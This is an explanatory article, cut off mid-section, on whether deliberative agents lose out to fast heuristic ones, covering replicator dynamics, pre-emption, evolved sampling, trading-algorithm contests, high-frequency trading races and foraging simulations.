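# Whether deliberative reasoning is outcompeted by heuristic policies in multi-agent systems

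## What would it mean for deliberation to be outcompeted?

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as an animal, a person, a trading program or a language model with access to tools. Some agents use time, energy or computation to work out what to do in the situation at hand. Others apply a fixed rule that needs almost none of these. When both kinds compete for the same food, customers or computing power, the benefit of careful decisions may or may not outweigh the effort of making them. Evolutionary game theory, the branch of mathematics that tracks how common each strategy becomes in a population, gives a way to work out whether it does.

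Classical game theory, which goes back to John von Neumann's papers of the 1920s, assumes that players reason and that each knows the others do. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that this easily leads to an infinite regress even with two players, since A thinks about B, who is thinking about A. In the 1970s John Maynard Smith and George Price dropped the assumption. They treated a player's payoff as its reproductive success, so strategies that earn more spread whether or not anyone understands why. A modeller can then treat reasoning as one more strategy, give it a payoff penalty and see whether it spreads.

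### Deliberative and heuristic agents

A deliberative agent spends time, energy or computation fitting its action to present circumstances, while a heuristic agent applies a fixed rule that is fast and takes little effort. Psychologists, who have done much of the modelling, call these controlled and automatic processing. Rand, Tomlin and colleagues (2017), in *Cyclical population dynamics of automatic versus controlled processing*, compare controlled processing to interpreted computer code, which runs slowly but adapts easily, and automatic processing to compiled code, which is fast but rigid. A heuristic can still provide for the future. Tomlin, Rand and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control*, mention squirrels with a hard-wired way of saving for the winter, which does not adjust to how much food the animal has already stored.

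Psychologists place heuristic and deliberative processes on a continuum, and Tomlin and colleagues add that the same process may count as automatic or controlled depending on what it competes with. Real agents also mix the two. Modellers separate them sharply for simplicity, but they draw the line in different places. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026), players exchange signals before they choose whether to cooperate. A player who always acts in line with its own signal, whatever the other player signals, counts as intuitive and has no reasoning cost. A player who responds to the other's signal, or who signals one thing and does another, has a reasoning cost. This model counts "cooperate only with those who send the right signal" as deliberation, though many people would call it a rule of thumb. A finding about deliberators in one model therefore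 applies to another only to the extent that deliberation has similar costs and flexibility in both.

### What deliberation costs and what it buys

An agent that takes time to decide risks pre-emption, which means losing a resource to a faster rival in the meantime. Thinking also uses energy and, in an artificial agent, computation that someone has to pay for. Time spent on one choice is also unavailable for others, and Rand and colleagues regard this opportunity cost as the minimum cost of controlled processing. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that automatic behaviour may also be more reliable. Neither team measured any of this; both assumed the costs in their models.

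A computation uses the same electricity whether or not other agents are present, but delay may do little harm to an agent alone with its food and a great deal to one surrounded by fast rivals. Rand and colleagues accordingly give deliberators two penalties, a fixed one and one that grows with the share of heuristic agents around them.

What the agent buys is flexibility. A heuristic fits the conditions under which it arose. When those conditions change, the rule runs on as before until selection replaces it, which takes generations, while a deliberative agent adjusts within its own lifetime. The value of adjusting depends on how far the world has moved, and Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, supply a way to measure it in a stylised setting. Each individual takes one of two actions, the environment is in one of two states, and only individuals whose action matches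 the state reproduce. A lineage grows fastest when the fraction of its members taking each action equals the probability that the action succeeds. If the true probability for one action is q and the lineage behaves as though it were f, the expected logarithmic growth that it loses in each generation is

q ln(q/f) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − f)).

A rule with f = 0.5 suits a world in which the true probability is 0.5. If that probability moves to 0.8, the loss is about 0.19, so a lineage that keeps the rule typically multiplies by about 18% less per generation than one that has refitted its behaviour. If the probability moves only to 0.55, the loss is about 0.005. Refitting is worthwhile when the growth lost to deliberation, in the same units, is smaller than the loss it avoids. Deliberation can therefore reduce growth substantially and still be worthwhile after a large change, but not after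 a small one.

Lo and Zhao also let agents choose how many variants of themselves to generate and test. When testing uses resources, the best number of variants rises as tests need fewer resources and as the problem gets easier. An agent can therefore deliberate too much as well as too little.

### Selection among artificial agents

Selection requires variation, copying, and some link between success and being copied. Genetic inheritance can meet these conditions, but so can imitation. Artificial agents undergo selection when operators copy the code or instructions of agents that perform well, investors and firms move money or computing power towards them, developers retrain models on behaviour that scored highly, or buyers replace one product with another. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, defines a program's fitness as the amount of computing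 power that humans allocate to its descendants. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, count both training and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators as selection pressures. They distinguish these from competitive pressure, which can exist where no adaptation is possible. A tournament between fixed programs involves competition but no selection if nobody copies the winner afterwards.

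A small experiment shows selection acting on how much computation agents use. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set twenty language-model agents to solve arithmetic problems for pay. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one, whose instructions were reworded from those of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for every token (the fragments of text that language models produce) and ignored mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% as instructions to skip the working spread. No agent knew the payment rule or received feedback, so none could have been strategising. The rewording doesn't explain the fall either, because accuracy drifted upwards to 67% in control runs with random replacement, though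 this rise was not statistically significant. The experiment covers one model and one kind of arithmetic problem, and its two markets differ in more than one respect, but it shows that charging for reasoning can be enough for selection to remove it.

Researchers dispute how far such selection already escapes human control. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition among corporations and militaries would give rise to agents with undesirable traits. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, discuss a distinction between "breeder" settings, which humans control, and open "ecosystem" settings. Maarten Boudry thinks the danger of an uncontrolled regime is overstated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders judge increasingly complex systems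 by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. This dispute matters less for the contest between deliberation and heuristics than one might expect, since the shares of deliberative and heuristic policies change in either setting. The setting does affect what counts as success, because under a breeder, accuracy helps an agent only if somebody checks its answers.

### The replicator equation and its outcomes

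Fitness is the payoff that decides whether a kind of agent becomes more or less common. Let x be the share of deliberative agents, f_D their fitness and f_H the fitness of heuristic agents. The average fitness of the population is x f_D + (1 − x) f_H. The replicator equation makes a strategy's share grow in proportion to its lead over that average, and for two types it reduces to

x′ = x(1 − x)(f_D − f_H),

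where x′ is the rate at which the share changes. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when either type is rare, and the sign of f_D − f_H gives the direction. According to Traulsen and Hauert, the equation describes genetic reproduction in proportion to fitness, and equally a population whose members imitate better performers with a probability proportional to the expected gain. Yin, Chen and Sinopoli (2026), in *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies*, note its wide use as an aggregate model of learning by agents of limited rationality.

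In a numerical example with payoffs in the style of those Rand and colleagues use, a perfectly fitted action earns 1. Deliberators always find it but lose 0.1 to thinking, so f_D = 0.9. Heuristic agents lose nothing to thinking but lose 0.4 through ill-fitting actions, so f_H = 0.6. The gap is 0.3 at every mixture, so deliberation dominates. Under the equation, deliberators starting at a 10% share initially gain at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027 per unit of time, and they reach 90% after about 15 units. If thinking instead subtracts 0.5, the gap becomes −0.1 and heuristic agents take over from any starting mixture.

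A strategy's payoff usually changes with how common it and its rivals are, which is called frequency dependence. Under frequency dependence, small changes to the example produce quite different results.

| Change to the example | f_D − f_H | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | Dominance: deliberators take over |
| The heuristic agents' loss shrinks as deliberators spread, to 0.4(1 − x) | 0.3 − 0.4x | Coexistence at 75% deliberators |
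| The loss stays at 0.4, but heuristic rivals add a cost of 0.5(1 − x) to deliberation | 0.5x − 0.2 | Bistability, with the threshold at 40% |

Coexistence is a stable mixture in which each strategy does better than the other when it is rare. When 50% of agents deliberate, deliberation earns 0.9 and the heuristic earns 0.8, so deliberation spreads. At 90%, deliberation still earns 0.9 but the heuristic earns 0.96, so deliberation declines. Rand and colleagues cite a 2008 biological model by Wolf, van Doorn and Weissing in which the right action is worth less the more agents choose it, and agents that respond to their surroundings persist alongside agents that do not.

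Under bistability, the population can reach either of two stable outcomes, depending on its starting mixture. If deliberators start below 40% of the population, they lose so much to quick rivals that they disappear. Above 40%, they take over, and a heuristic newcomer then earns only 0.6 compared with their 0.9. Deliberation may therefore be absent only because too few deliberators were present at the start.

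Payoffs here change linearly with the mixture, so the outcome depends on the gap when deliberators are very rare, g₀, and the gap when they are nearly universal, g₁. If the two have the same sign, one strategy dominates. If only g₀ is positive, the strategies coexist, and if only g₁ is positive, the population is bistable. In the last two cases, the balance point is x* = g₀/(g₀ − g₁), a rearrangement of the formula Traulsen and Hauert give for any game with two players and two strategies. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) links dominance to the prisoner's dilemma, bistability to the stag hunt and coexistence to the snowdrift game.

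With x as the only variable, the population can only move towards a resting point. A limit cycle, a lasting oscillation in the shares, becomes possible when a second variable, such as the state of the environment, responds to the population with a delay. For example, the heuristic agents' loss, a, might drift towards 0.4(1 − x) according to a′ = (0.4(1 − x) − a)/τ, where τ measures the delay. If the thinking cost is still 0.1 but heuristic rivals add 0.1(1 − x) to it, the two types earn the same when deliberators make up two thirds of the population. With a short delay, the population settles at that point. With τ above 45, it overshoots each time because deliberation still has the higher payoff when its share passes two thirds, and the shares rise and fall indefinitely. Rand and colleagues derive a threshold of this kind for their own model.

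The equation assumes an infinitely large population, which affects what "outcompeted" can mean. Under that assumption, a strategy's share can become tiny without reaching zero, and then recover. In a finite population, a strategy can die out, and copying alone will not bring it back. A strategy can also take over by luck. Traulsen and Hauert show that a single newcomer with no advantage does so with probability 1/N in a population of N agents. Even where the equation predicts coexistence, one type will eventually disappear by chance, although the average wait grows exponentially with population size.

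### Individual payoff, population share and collective welfare

People who say that heuristics beat deliberation may be making any of three claims. The payoff claim is that a deliberative agent earns less than the heuristic rival it meets. The share claim is that deliberative agents are becoming rarer. The welfare claim is that a population of deliberators does worse as a group than a population of heuristic agents would. Three small games show that each claim can be true while the other two are false. In these games, agents meet in random pairs, and any effort spent thinking is already subtracted from the payoffs.

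| The only true claim | Two deliberators earn | A mixed pair earns | Two heuristic agents earn | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower payoff | 4 each | deliberator 1, heuristic 3 | 2 each | with 80% deliberators: 3.4 against 2.8 |
| Falling share | 4 each | deliberator 2, heuristic 1 | 3 each | with 20% deliberators: 2.4 against 2.6 |
| Lower welfare | 2 each | deliberator 4, heuristic 1 | 3 each | with 50% deliberators: 3 against 2 |

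In the strict sense, a strategy is outcompeted when it loses share of the population. In the lower-payoff game, a deliberator loses every encounter with a heuristic agent, but deliberators still spread because most of their encounters are with each other. In the lower-welfare game, deliberators exploit heuristic agents, win every mixed encounter and take over, and the population's average payoff falls from 3 to 2. If "earns less" refers to the average over all encounters, the payoff claim and the share claim are equivalent, because the replicator equation uses that average. Errors arise when someone draws a conclusion about the population from a single contest or from an agent working alone. Tomlin and colleagues warn of this when they conclude that flexibility that is best for an isolated individual may not be best among rigid but efficient competitors.

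Share and welfare do move together in the special case where payoffs are fixed and offspring copy their parents exactly. Average fitness can then never fall. Harris derives a version of this result, Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, in which the rise in average fitness per generation equals the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. Average fitness can fall when payoffs depend on how common each strategy is, as in the lower-welfare game. It can also fall when copying is imperfect, and Harris constructs lineages of self-designing programs whose fitness declines towards zero.

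A simulation of how people adopt AI also shows that a strategy can spread even if it leaves a population worse off in the long run. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) compares using AI as a complement with using it as a substitute. Populations seeded with substitute users did better at first, but those seeded with complement users overtook them in cumulative outcome after 18 generations. Yet when the two strategies compete within one well-mixed population, complement users cannot keep substitute users from invading.

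## When does acting fast beat deciding well?

The more rivals an agent has and the longer it deliberates, the more likely a rival is to act first. A short calculation shows when deliberation is worth that risk.

### The pre-emption condition

Suppose an agent has found a resource, and acting at once by a rule of thumb yields a payoff of h. Deliberating for a time t would raise the payoff to d, provided the resource is still there at the end. Each of n rivals may seize it at rate r, which means that in a short interval Δt a given rival takes it with a probability of about rΔt. The resource survives one such interval with probability 1 − nrΔt. It survives all t/Δt of them with probability (1 − nrΔt)^(t/Δt), which approaches exp(−nrt) as the intervals shrink. If the agent gets nothing when a rival is quicker, it should deliberate only if

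d·exp(−nrt) > h, or equivalently n < ln(d/h)/(rt).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that d = 1, h = 0.6 and rt = 0.1, so that each rival has a roughly 10% chance of seizing the resource while the agent thinks. Against five rivals, deliberation yields 0.607 on average, slightly more than the heuristic's 0.6. Against six, it yields 0.549, so acting at once is better. For deliberation to remain the better choice against ten rivals, the agent must either halve its thinking time or raise the ratio d/h from 1.67 to 2.78.

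The result also depends on the payoff, c, that a slow agent gets if the resource is gone. Deliberation is better when the probability that the resource survives exceeds (h − c)/(d − c). For the agent in the example, deliberation is still better with up to eight rivals if c = 0.3, but with only up to three if arriving late means a loss, with c = −0.3.

Most agents can vary how long they think. If the payoff d(t) rises gradually with thinking time, the agent should keep thinking until the proportional rate of improvement, d′(t)/d(t), has fallen to nr. Adding rivals raises nr and so shortens the best thinking time. Suppose the payoff starts at 0.6 and approaches 1 as d(t) = 1 − 0.4exp(−kt), where k measures how quickly thought improves the choice. The best thinking time is 0.69/k when nr is a quarter of k, 0.18/k when nr is half of k, and zero once nr exceeds two thirds of k.

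The seizure rate depends on what the rivals are doing. A rival that is still deliberating takes nothing, so n counts only the fast rivals, and deliberation becomes safer as more agents deliberate. This pushes a population towards bistability. Models of foraging populations assume a speed advantage of this kind. The condition overstates the heuristic's payoff when several fast agents arrive together, because it assumes that an agent that acts at once is certain to get the resource.

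Delay can be harmful even without rivals. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) and Knight (1993) tested agents in Tileworld, a simulated grid that keeps changing while the agent plans, so a plan may be out of date by the time it is ready. If opportunities disappear on their own at rate s, the exponent in the condition becomes −(nr + s)t, and an agent with no competitors may still do better by not deliberating.

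### Competition and the evolution of sampling

The condition implies that agents under stronger competition should gather less information before choosing. Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig (2015) tested this in *The Janus face of Darwinian competition*, using simulated agents whose decision rules evolved. Each agent held an urn of known average value and could draw samples from another urn of unknown value. The averages were 1, 2, 3 or 4, and individual draws had a variance between 0.1 and 5. After each draw, the agent could keep its own urn, take the other or draw again, up to 100 times. The simulation imposed no penalty for sampling, so any disadvantage from sampling more could come only from competition.

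An agent's rule set the probability of each action based on how many samples the agent had drawn and how far their average was from the value of its own urn. The population contained 1,024 agents. In each round, every agent played four random opponents if the game required an opponent. Then 1% of the population was replaced by offspring of agents chosen in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring's rules could mutate. Hintze and colleagues ran this simulation 100 times in each of three environments, for 500,000 rounds each time.

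Under indirect competition, each agent sampled alone and competed with rivals only afterward, to reproduce. Under direct competition, two agents sampled the same urn until one decided, and the other kept the urn it already held. Under extreme competition, each agent sampled its opponent's urn and could claim it, so the slower agent might have to accept an urn its rival had just rejected.

| Environment | Sampling that evolved | Average payoff from random choice | Highest possible average | Average after evolution |
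|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Most, and more when draws were noisier | 2.5 | 3.33 | 3.12 |
| Direct | Less, with a weaker response to noise | 2.5 | 3.125 | 3.01 |
| Extreme | One draw, however noisy | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.49 |

Under extreme competition, sampling fell to one draw, the minimum the rules allowed. The loss of accuracy depends on the noise. If two urns differ in average value by 1 and the variance is 0.1, a single draw identifies the better urn 99.9% of the time. With a variance of 5, it does so only 67% of the time, and four draws would raise the figure to 81%. Agents in the extreme environment gave up this improvement because a rival could act while they made the extra draws.

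The payoff of 2.49, which Hintze and colleagues also cite as a sign of the damage, is weaker evidence than it appears. Random choice would earn the same, but two agents in the extreme environment divide two urns between them, so their average payoff is 2.5 however well or badly they choose. A coin toss also settles every game in which one agent tries to take an urn that the other tries to keep, which happens when both judge correctly at the same moment. Games against randomly generated rules provide better evidence. The evolved agents chose much better than these rules under indirect competition, somewhat better under direct competition and no better under extreme competition.

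Direct competition did little harm. Agents facing it sampled less, yet they achieved about 82% of the possible improvement over random choice, compared with 74% for agents that sampled undisturbed. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the environments offer different choices, but they show that competition can reduce deliberation without lowering payoffs much. The serious loss came when a slow agent could be left with only what its rival had not taken, which corresponds to a low value of c in the pre-emption condition.

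Hintze and colleagues compare their agents to hermit crabs, which regularly outgrow their shells. A crab alone with an empty shell inspects it carefully, but if another crab is nearby, it may lose the shell by hesitating. People also play a version of the sampling game. Hintze and colleagues cite *Rivals in the dark* (2014), by Phillips, Hertwig, Kareev and Avrahami, as evidence that competition can make human decisions less accurate.

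### Automated traders when computing time counts

Financial markets offer a harder test, because trading algorithms are designed to make money and their computing times can be measured. Most large exchanges run a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can post a price or accept someone else's at any time. The exchange lists the outstanding offers in an order book. In the standard experiment, each trader has a private limit price, the most it may pay as a buyer or the least it may accept as a seller. Its profit is the difference between that limit and its trade price.

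Researchers at the University of Bristol have run contests between six published algorithms in simulated markets of this type. In *Time Matters* (2021), Hanifan, Watson and colleagues measured the average computing times of five of them over more than 52 million calls. They cite an earlier estimate by Snashall and Cliff for the sixth, GDX.

| Algorithm | How it sets its price | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
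| Giveaway | Quotes its own limit price | 4.2 microseconds |
| Shaver | Improves on the best current offer by the smallest allowed step | 6.9 microseconds |
| ZIC | Picks a random price within its limit | 7.1 microseconds |
| ZIP | Adjusts its profit margin after each quote and trade | 8.4 microseconds |
| AA | Estimates the market's equilibrium price and adjusts its margin to suit | 9.5 microseconds |
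| GDX | Estimates how likely each price is to succeed, then plans ahead to maximise long-term profit | About ten times as long as AA |

For years the accepted ranking of trading algorithms was AA first, then GDX, ZIP and ZIC. Many of the results behind it came from simulators that stopped the clock while a trader calculated, so the market stayed the same however long an algorithm took. Rollins and Cliff (2020), in *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, built a simulator in which every trader runs on its own thread with an equal share of processing time, so a fast algorithm can submit an order and begin the next while a slow one is still working out its first price. They tested four pairs of algorithms, each at 19 different ratios with 500 market sessions per ratio, and counted the sessions in which each algorithm made the higher average profit per trader.

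| Pairing | Sessions won by the first algorithm, clock stopped | Sessions won by the first algorithm, clock running |
|---|---|---|
| AA against ZIC | 75% | 78% |
| AA against ZIP | 81% | 46% |
| GDX against ZIC | 58% | 45% |
| GDX against ZIP | 69% | 27% |

Three of the four results reversed. GDX, which does by far the most calculation, lost to an algorithm that picks prices at random. ZIP did best overall. It learns from every trade rather than following a fixed rule, but this learning takes little computation. The results are therefore evidence against computationally heavy deliberation more than against adaptation.

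The results also depended on the mix of traders. In the real-time simulator, AA still beat ZIP when AA traders were a small minority, but lost once they made up more than half the market. GDX and ZIC each tended to win when they were the minority, in both simulators. If traders copied whichever algorithm was earning more, this pattern would lead to coexistence. However, traders did not switch algorithms in these contests, and the number of sessions won does not measure how large the differences in profit were.

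In a larger study, *Methods Matter*, Cliff and Rollins (2020) tested all fifteen pairings of the six algorithms in 1.14 million sessions. They highlighted the success of Giveaway, which always quotes its own limit and so builds no profit into its quotes. In the most realistic condition, with the clock running and the equilibrium price moving, it won 71% of sessions against GDX and 52% against ZIP. Giveaway can still profit because the exchange executes each trade at the price of the order already in the book. A Giveaway buyer with a limit of 100 bids 100, but if someone is already offering to sell at 90, it pays 90 and keeps the difference. Bidding its limit also means it never misses such a chance.

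Speed is only part of this success. Giveaway also beat ZIP with the clock stopped, when fast calculation gives no advantage, and by a larger margin of 62%. In some other results, a slow algorithm gained once time counted. With moving prices, Shaver won 80% of sessions against GDX when the clock stopped but only 14% when it ran, although GDX takes more than ten times as long to calculate. GDX also went from losing heavily against AA to winning 54% of sessions. Cliff and Rollins do not explain these reversals. Something about trading in parallel evidently helps GDX against certain opponents more than its slowness hurts it.

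In the same condition, no algorithm beat all the others. Giveaway beat GDX, GDX beat AA, and AA beat Giveaway. There may therefore be no best trader even when every computing time is known, as Rollins and Cliff had already suspected.

Hanifan and colleagues isolated the effect of speed more cleanly. They kept the older simulator and changed only how often each trader could act, in proportion to its speed. They then slowed AA down step by step until it lost its lead. AA stayed ahead of ZIP and Giveaway until it was between 10 and 20 times slower than its rival, and ahead of ZIC until it was between 5 and 10 times slower. It lost its lead over Shaver before it was even twice as slow. How much slowness AA's better pricing can make up for therefore varies greatly with the opponent. This is probably because Shaver responds directly to the best offer in the book and so takes the position AA is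 trying to occupy, while ZIC and Giveaway ignore the book when they set their prices.

At the algorithms' real speeds, AA takes 1.38 times as long as Shaver. This difference let Shaver earn significantly more than AA, reversing the result at equal speeds. Most other pairings showed no significant difference because their computing times were too similar. Shaver's advantage may not hold generally, because it came from a market with fixed supply and demand and equal numbers of each type. In the threaded simulator, AA won most sessions against Shaver with both fixed and moving prices.

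A trader can also gain from good timing without calculating quickly. Hanifan and colleagues describe how the economist Todd Kaplan won a 1990 tournament at the Santa Fe Institute with a rule of thumb. His program waited while others negotiated, then took the deal when the two sides' prices were close or time was running out. The rule depends on other traders to discover a reasonable price, and markets become less efficient when too many traders follow it. Hanifan and colleagues gave ZIP a simpler timing rule, which makes it concede on price if it has waited too long, and concede more near the deadline. The modified ZIP earned significantly more than the original, both in markets of its own kind and in mixed ones.

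Later work from Bristol shows that a sophisticated trader can also be fast if the computation is done in advance. Cismaru (2024), in *DeepTraderX*, trained a small neural network on about 13 million snapshots of the order book, taken from nearly 12,000 simulated sessions between other algorithms. Training took about 22 hours on a supercomputer, but in the market the network only has to turn 13 numbers describing the current situation into a price. It won six of eight contests in the threaded simulator, including all four in which it made up only two of the forty traders. In the four evenly divided markets, it beat ZIC and GDX, tied with AA and lost to ZIP.

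The trained network does not learn or plan during trading, so it counts as a heuristic agent, though an unusually well-informed one. Its results suggest that a trader can keep much of the benefit of computation without being slow, if market conditions resemble those in its training. Cismaru did not test this limit very hard, since the same simulator supplied the training data and the contests. Cismaru also left the link between the network's response time and its profits to future work.

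### Speed races on real exchanges

Simulations show that speed can decide a contest, but not how often it does in practice. Ordinary market data cannot show this either, because the order book doesn't record traders who arrive too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. These roughly 2.2 billion messages include failed attempts to trade or to withdraw an offer.

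Aquilina and colleagues were looking for latency arbitrage, in which traders race to exploit a price that new public information has just made out of date. If the price of a contract on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago, existing offers to trade funds that track the index become mispriced. Fast traders try to accept those offers before their owners can cancel them. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price, on the same side of the market and at practically the same time, and at least one succeeded while another failed.

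For a company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British shares, such races occurred 537 times a day on average, or about once a minute, and accounted for around 22% of trading volume. The winner most commonly beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In the Bristol measurements, AA needed 2.6 microseconds more than Shaver, so even a little extra calculation could use up a good part of a typical winning margin. Luck decided about 4% of races, in which the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's but small random delays inside the exchange's computers put it ahead.

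In these races, the opportunity is so obvious that further thought would hardly improve the response, so they are not evidence that poor decisions beat good ones. In the pre-emption condition, d and h are therefore almost equal and ln(d/h) is close to zero, which means that practically no thinking time is worthwhile, even with a single rival. The firms do their thinking beforehand, when they design algorithms, build them into hardware and set up microwave links between cities. The data contain no information on how much the traders behind the remaining 78% of volume deliberate.

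The races do show who loses money by being slow. Six firms won 82% of them. Those firms made about 80% of the trades that took an offer during a race but had posted only 42% of the offers taken, while everyone else had posted the other 58%. A trader whose outdated offer is accepted loses money rather than just missing an opportunity, so this is the case where c is negative and even a few fast rivals make delay too dangerous.

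Each race is worth about £2 on average, and around a fifth turn out to be unprofitable one second later. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at about £60 million a year for British shares and extrapolate to roughly $5 billion a year for shares worldwide. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. It is based on 2015 data from one exchange, scaled up by trading volume and volatility.

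### Removing the reward for being first

Speed is profitable in trading partly because exchanges treat time as continuous and process orders one by one. Even if several traders receive the same news simultaneously and use identical equipment, one of them comes first and takes the profit. Budish, Cramton and Shim argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that this leads to socially wasteful spending on speed. It also harms investors, because anyone who posts an offer must charge enough to cover the risk that a faster trader will exploit it. All the competitors can therefore become faster without any gain for the market as a whole.

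Their remedy is the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects the orders that arrive during a short interval and processes them together at the end. An early order has no priority over a later one in the same interval, so traders have to compete on price. Suppose each interval lasts a tenth of a second. An advantage of 10 microseconds then matters only if the news breaks in the last 10 microseconds of an interval, which happens once in 10,000 times.

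Batching also changes the pre-emption condition. Suppose the interval has length T and the news arrives at a random moment within it. An agent that deliberates for a time t shorter than T misses the auction with probability t/T. If missing it means losing the opportunity, and every order that arrives in time has the same claim, deliberation is better when d(1 − t/T) > h. The number of rivals no longer appears in the condition, because additional rivals reduce fast and slow agents' chances by the same proportion. With d = 1 and h = 0.6, deliberation is better if it takes less than 40% of the interval.

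Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. They derived this from traders' behaviour on a continuous exchange, and traders might behave differently if the exchange switched to processing orders in batches. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, reports that defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and makes it easier to find someone to trade with. Critics say it makes markets unstable and puts investors without expensive equipment at a disadvantage. The 17% saving would come only from ending latency arbitrage, which a reform could do while leaving most automated trading in place.

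A batch auction protects deliberation only if it finishes within the auction's interval. A tenth of a second is more than enough for GDX, which needs around 100 microseconds, but too short for a person who takes several seconds to read the news. Longer intervals would accommodate slower thinkers, but everyone would wait longer to trade.

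## When do planners survive alongside fast consumers?

An agent that loses contests for food to faster rivals can still do well if it makes better use of the food it gets. Whether this makes up for being slower depends on how much food there is and how many rivals are looking for it. Two linked models from 2015 address this question for populations whose members either eat food as soon as they find it or ration it.

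### Agents that plan some of the time

Tomlin and colleagues simulated agents that, in each time step, deliberate with probability C and otherwise follow a heuristic. C stays the same throughout an agent's life, so the agent cannot deliberate more when planning would help or less when a rival is near.

Every agent has an energy level that falls by a fixed amount each step. It finds food with probability R, the richness of the environment. Eating raises its energy, but the same amount of food adds less when its energy is already high. An agent following the heuristic eats everything it finds. An agent that deliberates decides how much to eat now and stores the rest, based on its energy, its existing store and how often it has obtained food in the past. It doesn't count food that rivals took, so crowding makes it expect food to be scarce. When it finds nothing, it can eat from its store. It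 can't do this while following the heuristic, so acting impulsively doesn't use up food it saved earlier.

When two agents find the same food and only one is deliberating, the other takes all of it. If both or neither are deliberating, one of them gets it at random. These encounters become more common as the population size, N, grows.

An agent's fitness is its average energy. Tomlin and colleagues computed fitness in advance, in 30,000 simulations of 1,000 steps each, and looked up the results as the population evolved. They used a Wright–Fisher process, in which N offspring replaced the whole population each generation. The simulation drew each offspring's parent at random, with a probability proportional to the parent's fitness, and could draw the same parent repeatedly. Offspring inherited their parent's C, but in 5% of cases a mutation raised or lowered it by 0.02. All agents began with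 C = 0, so a lineage needed at least 50 upward mutations to become fully deliberative.

### Fixed populations and food supplies

Tomlin and colleagues first held N and R constant for 100,000 generations. They compared three levels of richness: 0.005, 0.025 and 0.125. At these levels, an agent without rivals finds food every 200, 40 and 8 steps on average, respectively.

Larger populations favoured the heuristic because they produced more contests, which deliberating agents lose. Richer environments also favoured it, because an agent gains little by storing food when it will soon find more, and because contests are more frequent when more agents are finding food. Deliberation therefore survived at larger population sizes when food was scarce than when it was plentiful.

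In the richer environments, some population sizes led to an intermediate value of C. Each agent there deliberated with a stable probability at each step and otherwise followed the heuristic, so the two strategies coexisted within individual agents rather than between two kinds of agent.

Starting every simulation at C = 0 would make a bistable system look like one in which the heuristic always wins. A final value of C near zero does not show that an established population of planners would have lost.

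### When planning makes the population grow

Planning raises average energy, and a better-fed population may grow. In a second set of simulations, the population size N rose by a small fixed number each generation if average energy was above a narrow band around a threshold, fell by the same number if it was below the band, and stayed constant within it. Richness remained at 0.005, the scarcest level.

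With a low threshold, populations grew easily. Those that started small had few contests, so deliberation spread, energy rose and the populations expanded. This led to more contests, which gave the heuristic the advantage again, and deliberation declined. Populations that started large reached the same final state without deliberation ever becoming common. At an intermediate threshold, large and small populations both settled at a moderate level of deliberation, but in the small ones deliberation first peaked at a higher level.

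A high threshold produced the opposite pattern. Only efficient use of food could keep a population from shrinking, and small populations died out before deliberation had evolved far enough. Large populations survived heavier losses and lasted until deliberation had spread to all their members. They then began to grow and ended with C close to 1.

Under the growth rule, N stops changing only when average energy is close to the threshold. A stable population therefore has about that much energy per agent, however much its members deliberate, so in the long run planning supports a larger population rather than raising average energy.

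These simulations also provide some evidence that crowding can reverse the spread of deliberation as well as prevent it. In the populations that started small under a low threshold, deliberation reached a high level before it began to decline.

### When planning enriches the environment

Deliberation may also make food more plentiful, for example through better farming. To represent this, Tomlin and colleagues fixed N at 10,000 and let R change. R rose by a fixed amount each generation when the product of average energy and average C exceeded a threshold. When the product was too low, R fell, but never below its starting value, R₀. They used the product because they assumed that innovation requires both spare energy and deliberation.

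When R₀ was low, deliberation evolved, but agents had too little energy to improve their environment. Deliberation did not evolve when R₀ was high because it offered too little advantage. At intermediate values, the population went through lasting cycles. Deliberation spread, energy rose and the environment became richer. Storing food then mattered less, and agents that rarely deliberated prospered on the abundance others had created. As deliberation declined, the environment's richness, R, fell back to R₀, where planning was worthwhile again.

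Cycles appeared at all three thresholds that Tomlin and colleagues tried. When they raised the threshold from low to intermediate, fewer populations enriched their environment, but the resulting cycles were larger. At the highest threshold, only two populations enriched their environment.

### A model with two kinds of agent

Tomlin and colleagues' simulations were too complex to show exactly which conditions cause cycles. *Evolutionary game dynamics of controlled and automatic decision-making* (Toupo, Strogatz and colleagues, 2015) therefore uses a simpler model that can be analysed with the replicator equation. In this model, each agent either always plans or always follows the heuristic, and x is the share of planners.

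The model has two environmental parameters. The average probability of finding food in a time step is ρ, and β measures the speed advantage of heuristic agents. The probability of acquiring food is

p_H = ρ(1 + βx) for a heuristic agent, and

p_D = ρ(1 − β(1 − x)) for a planner.

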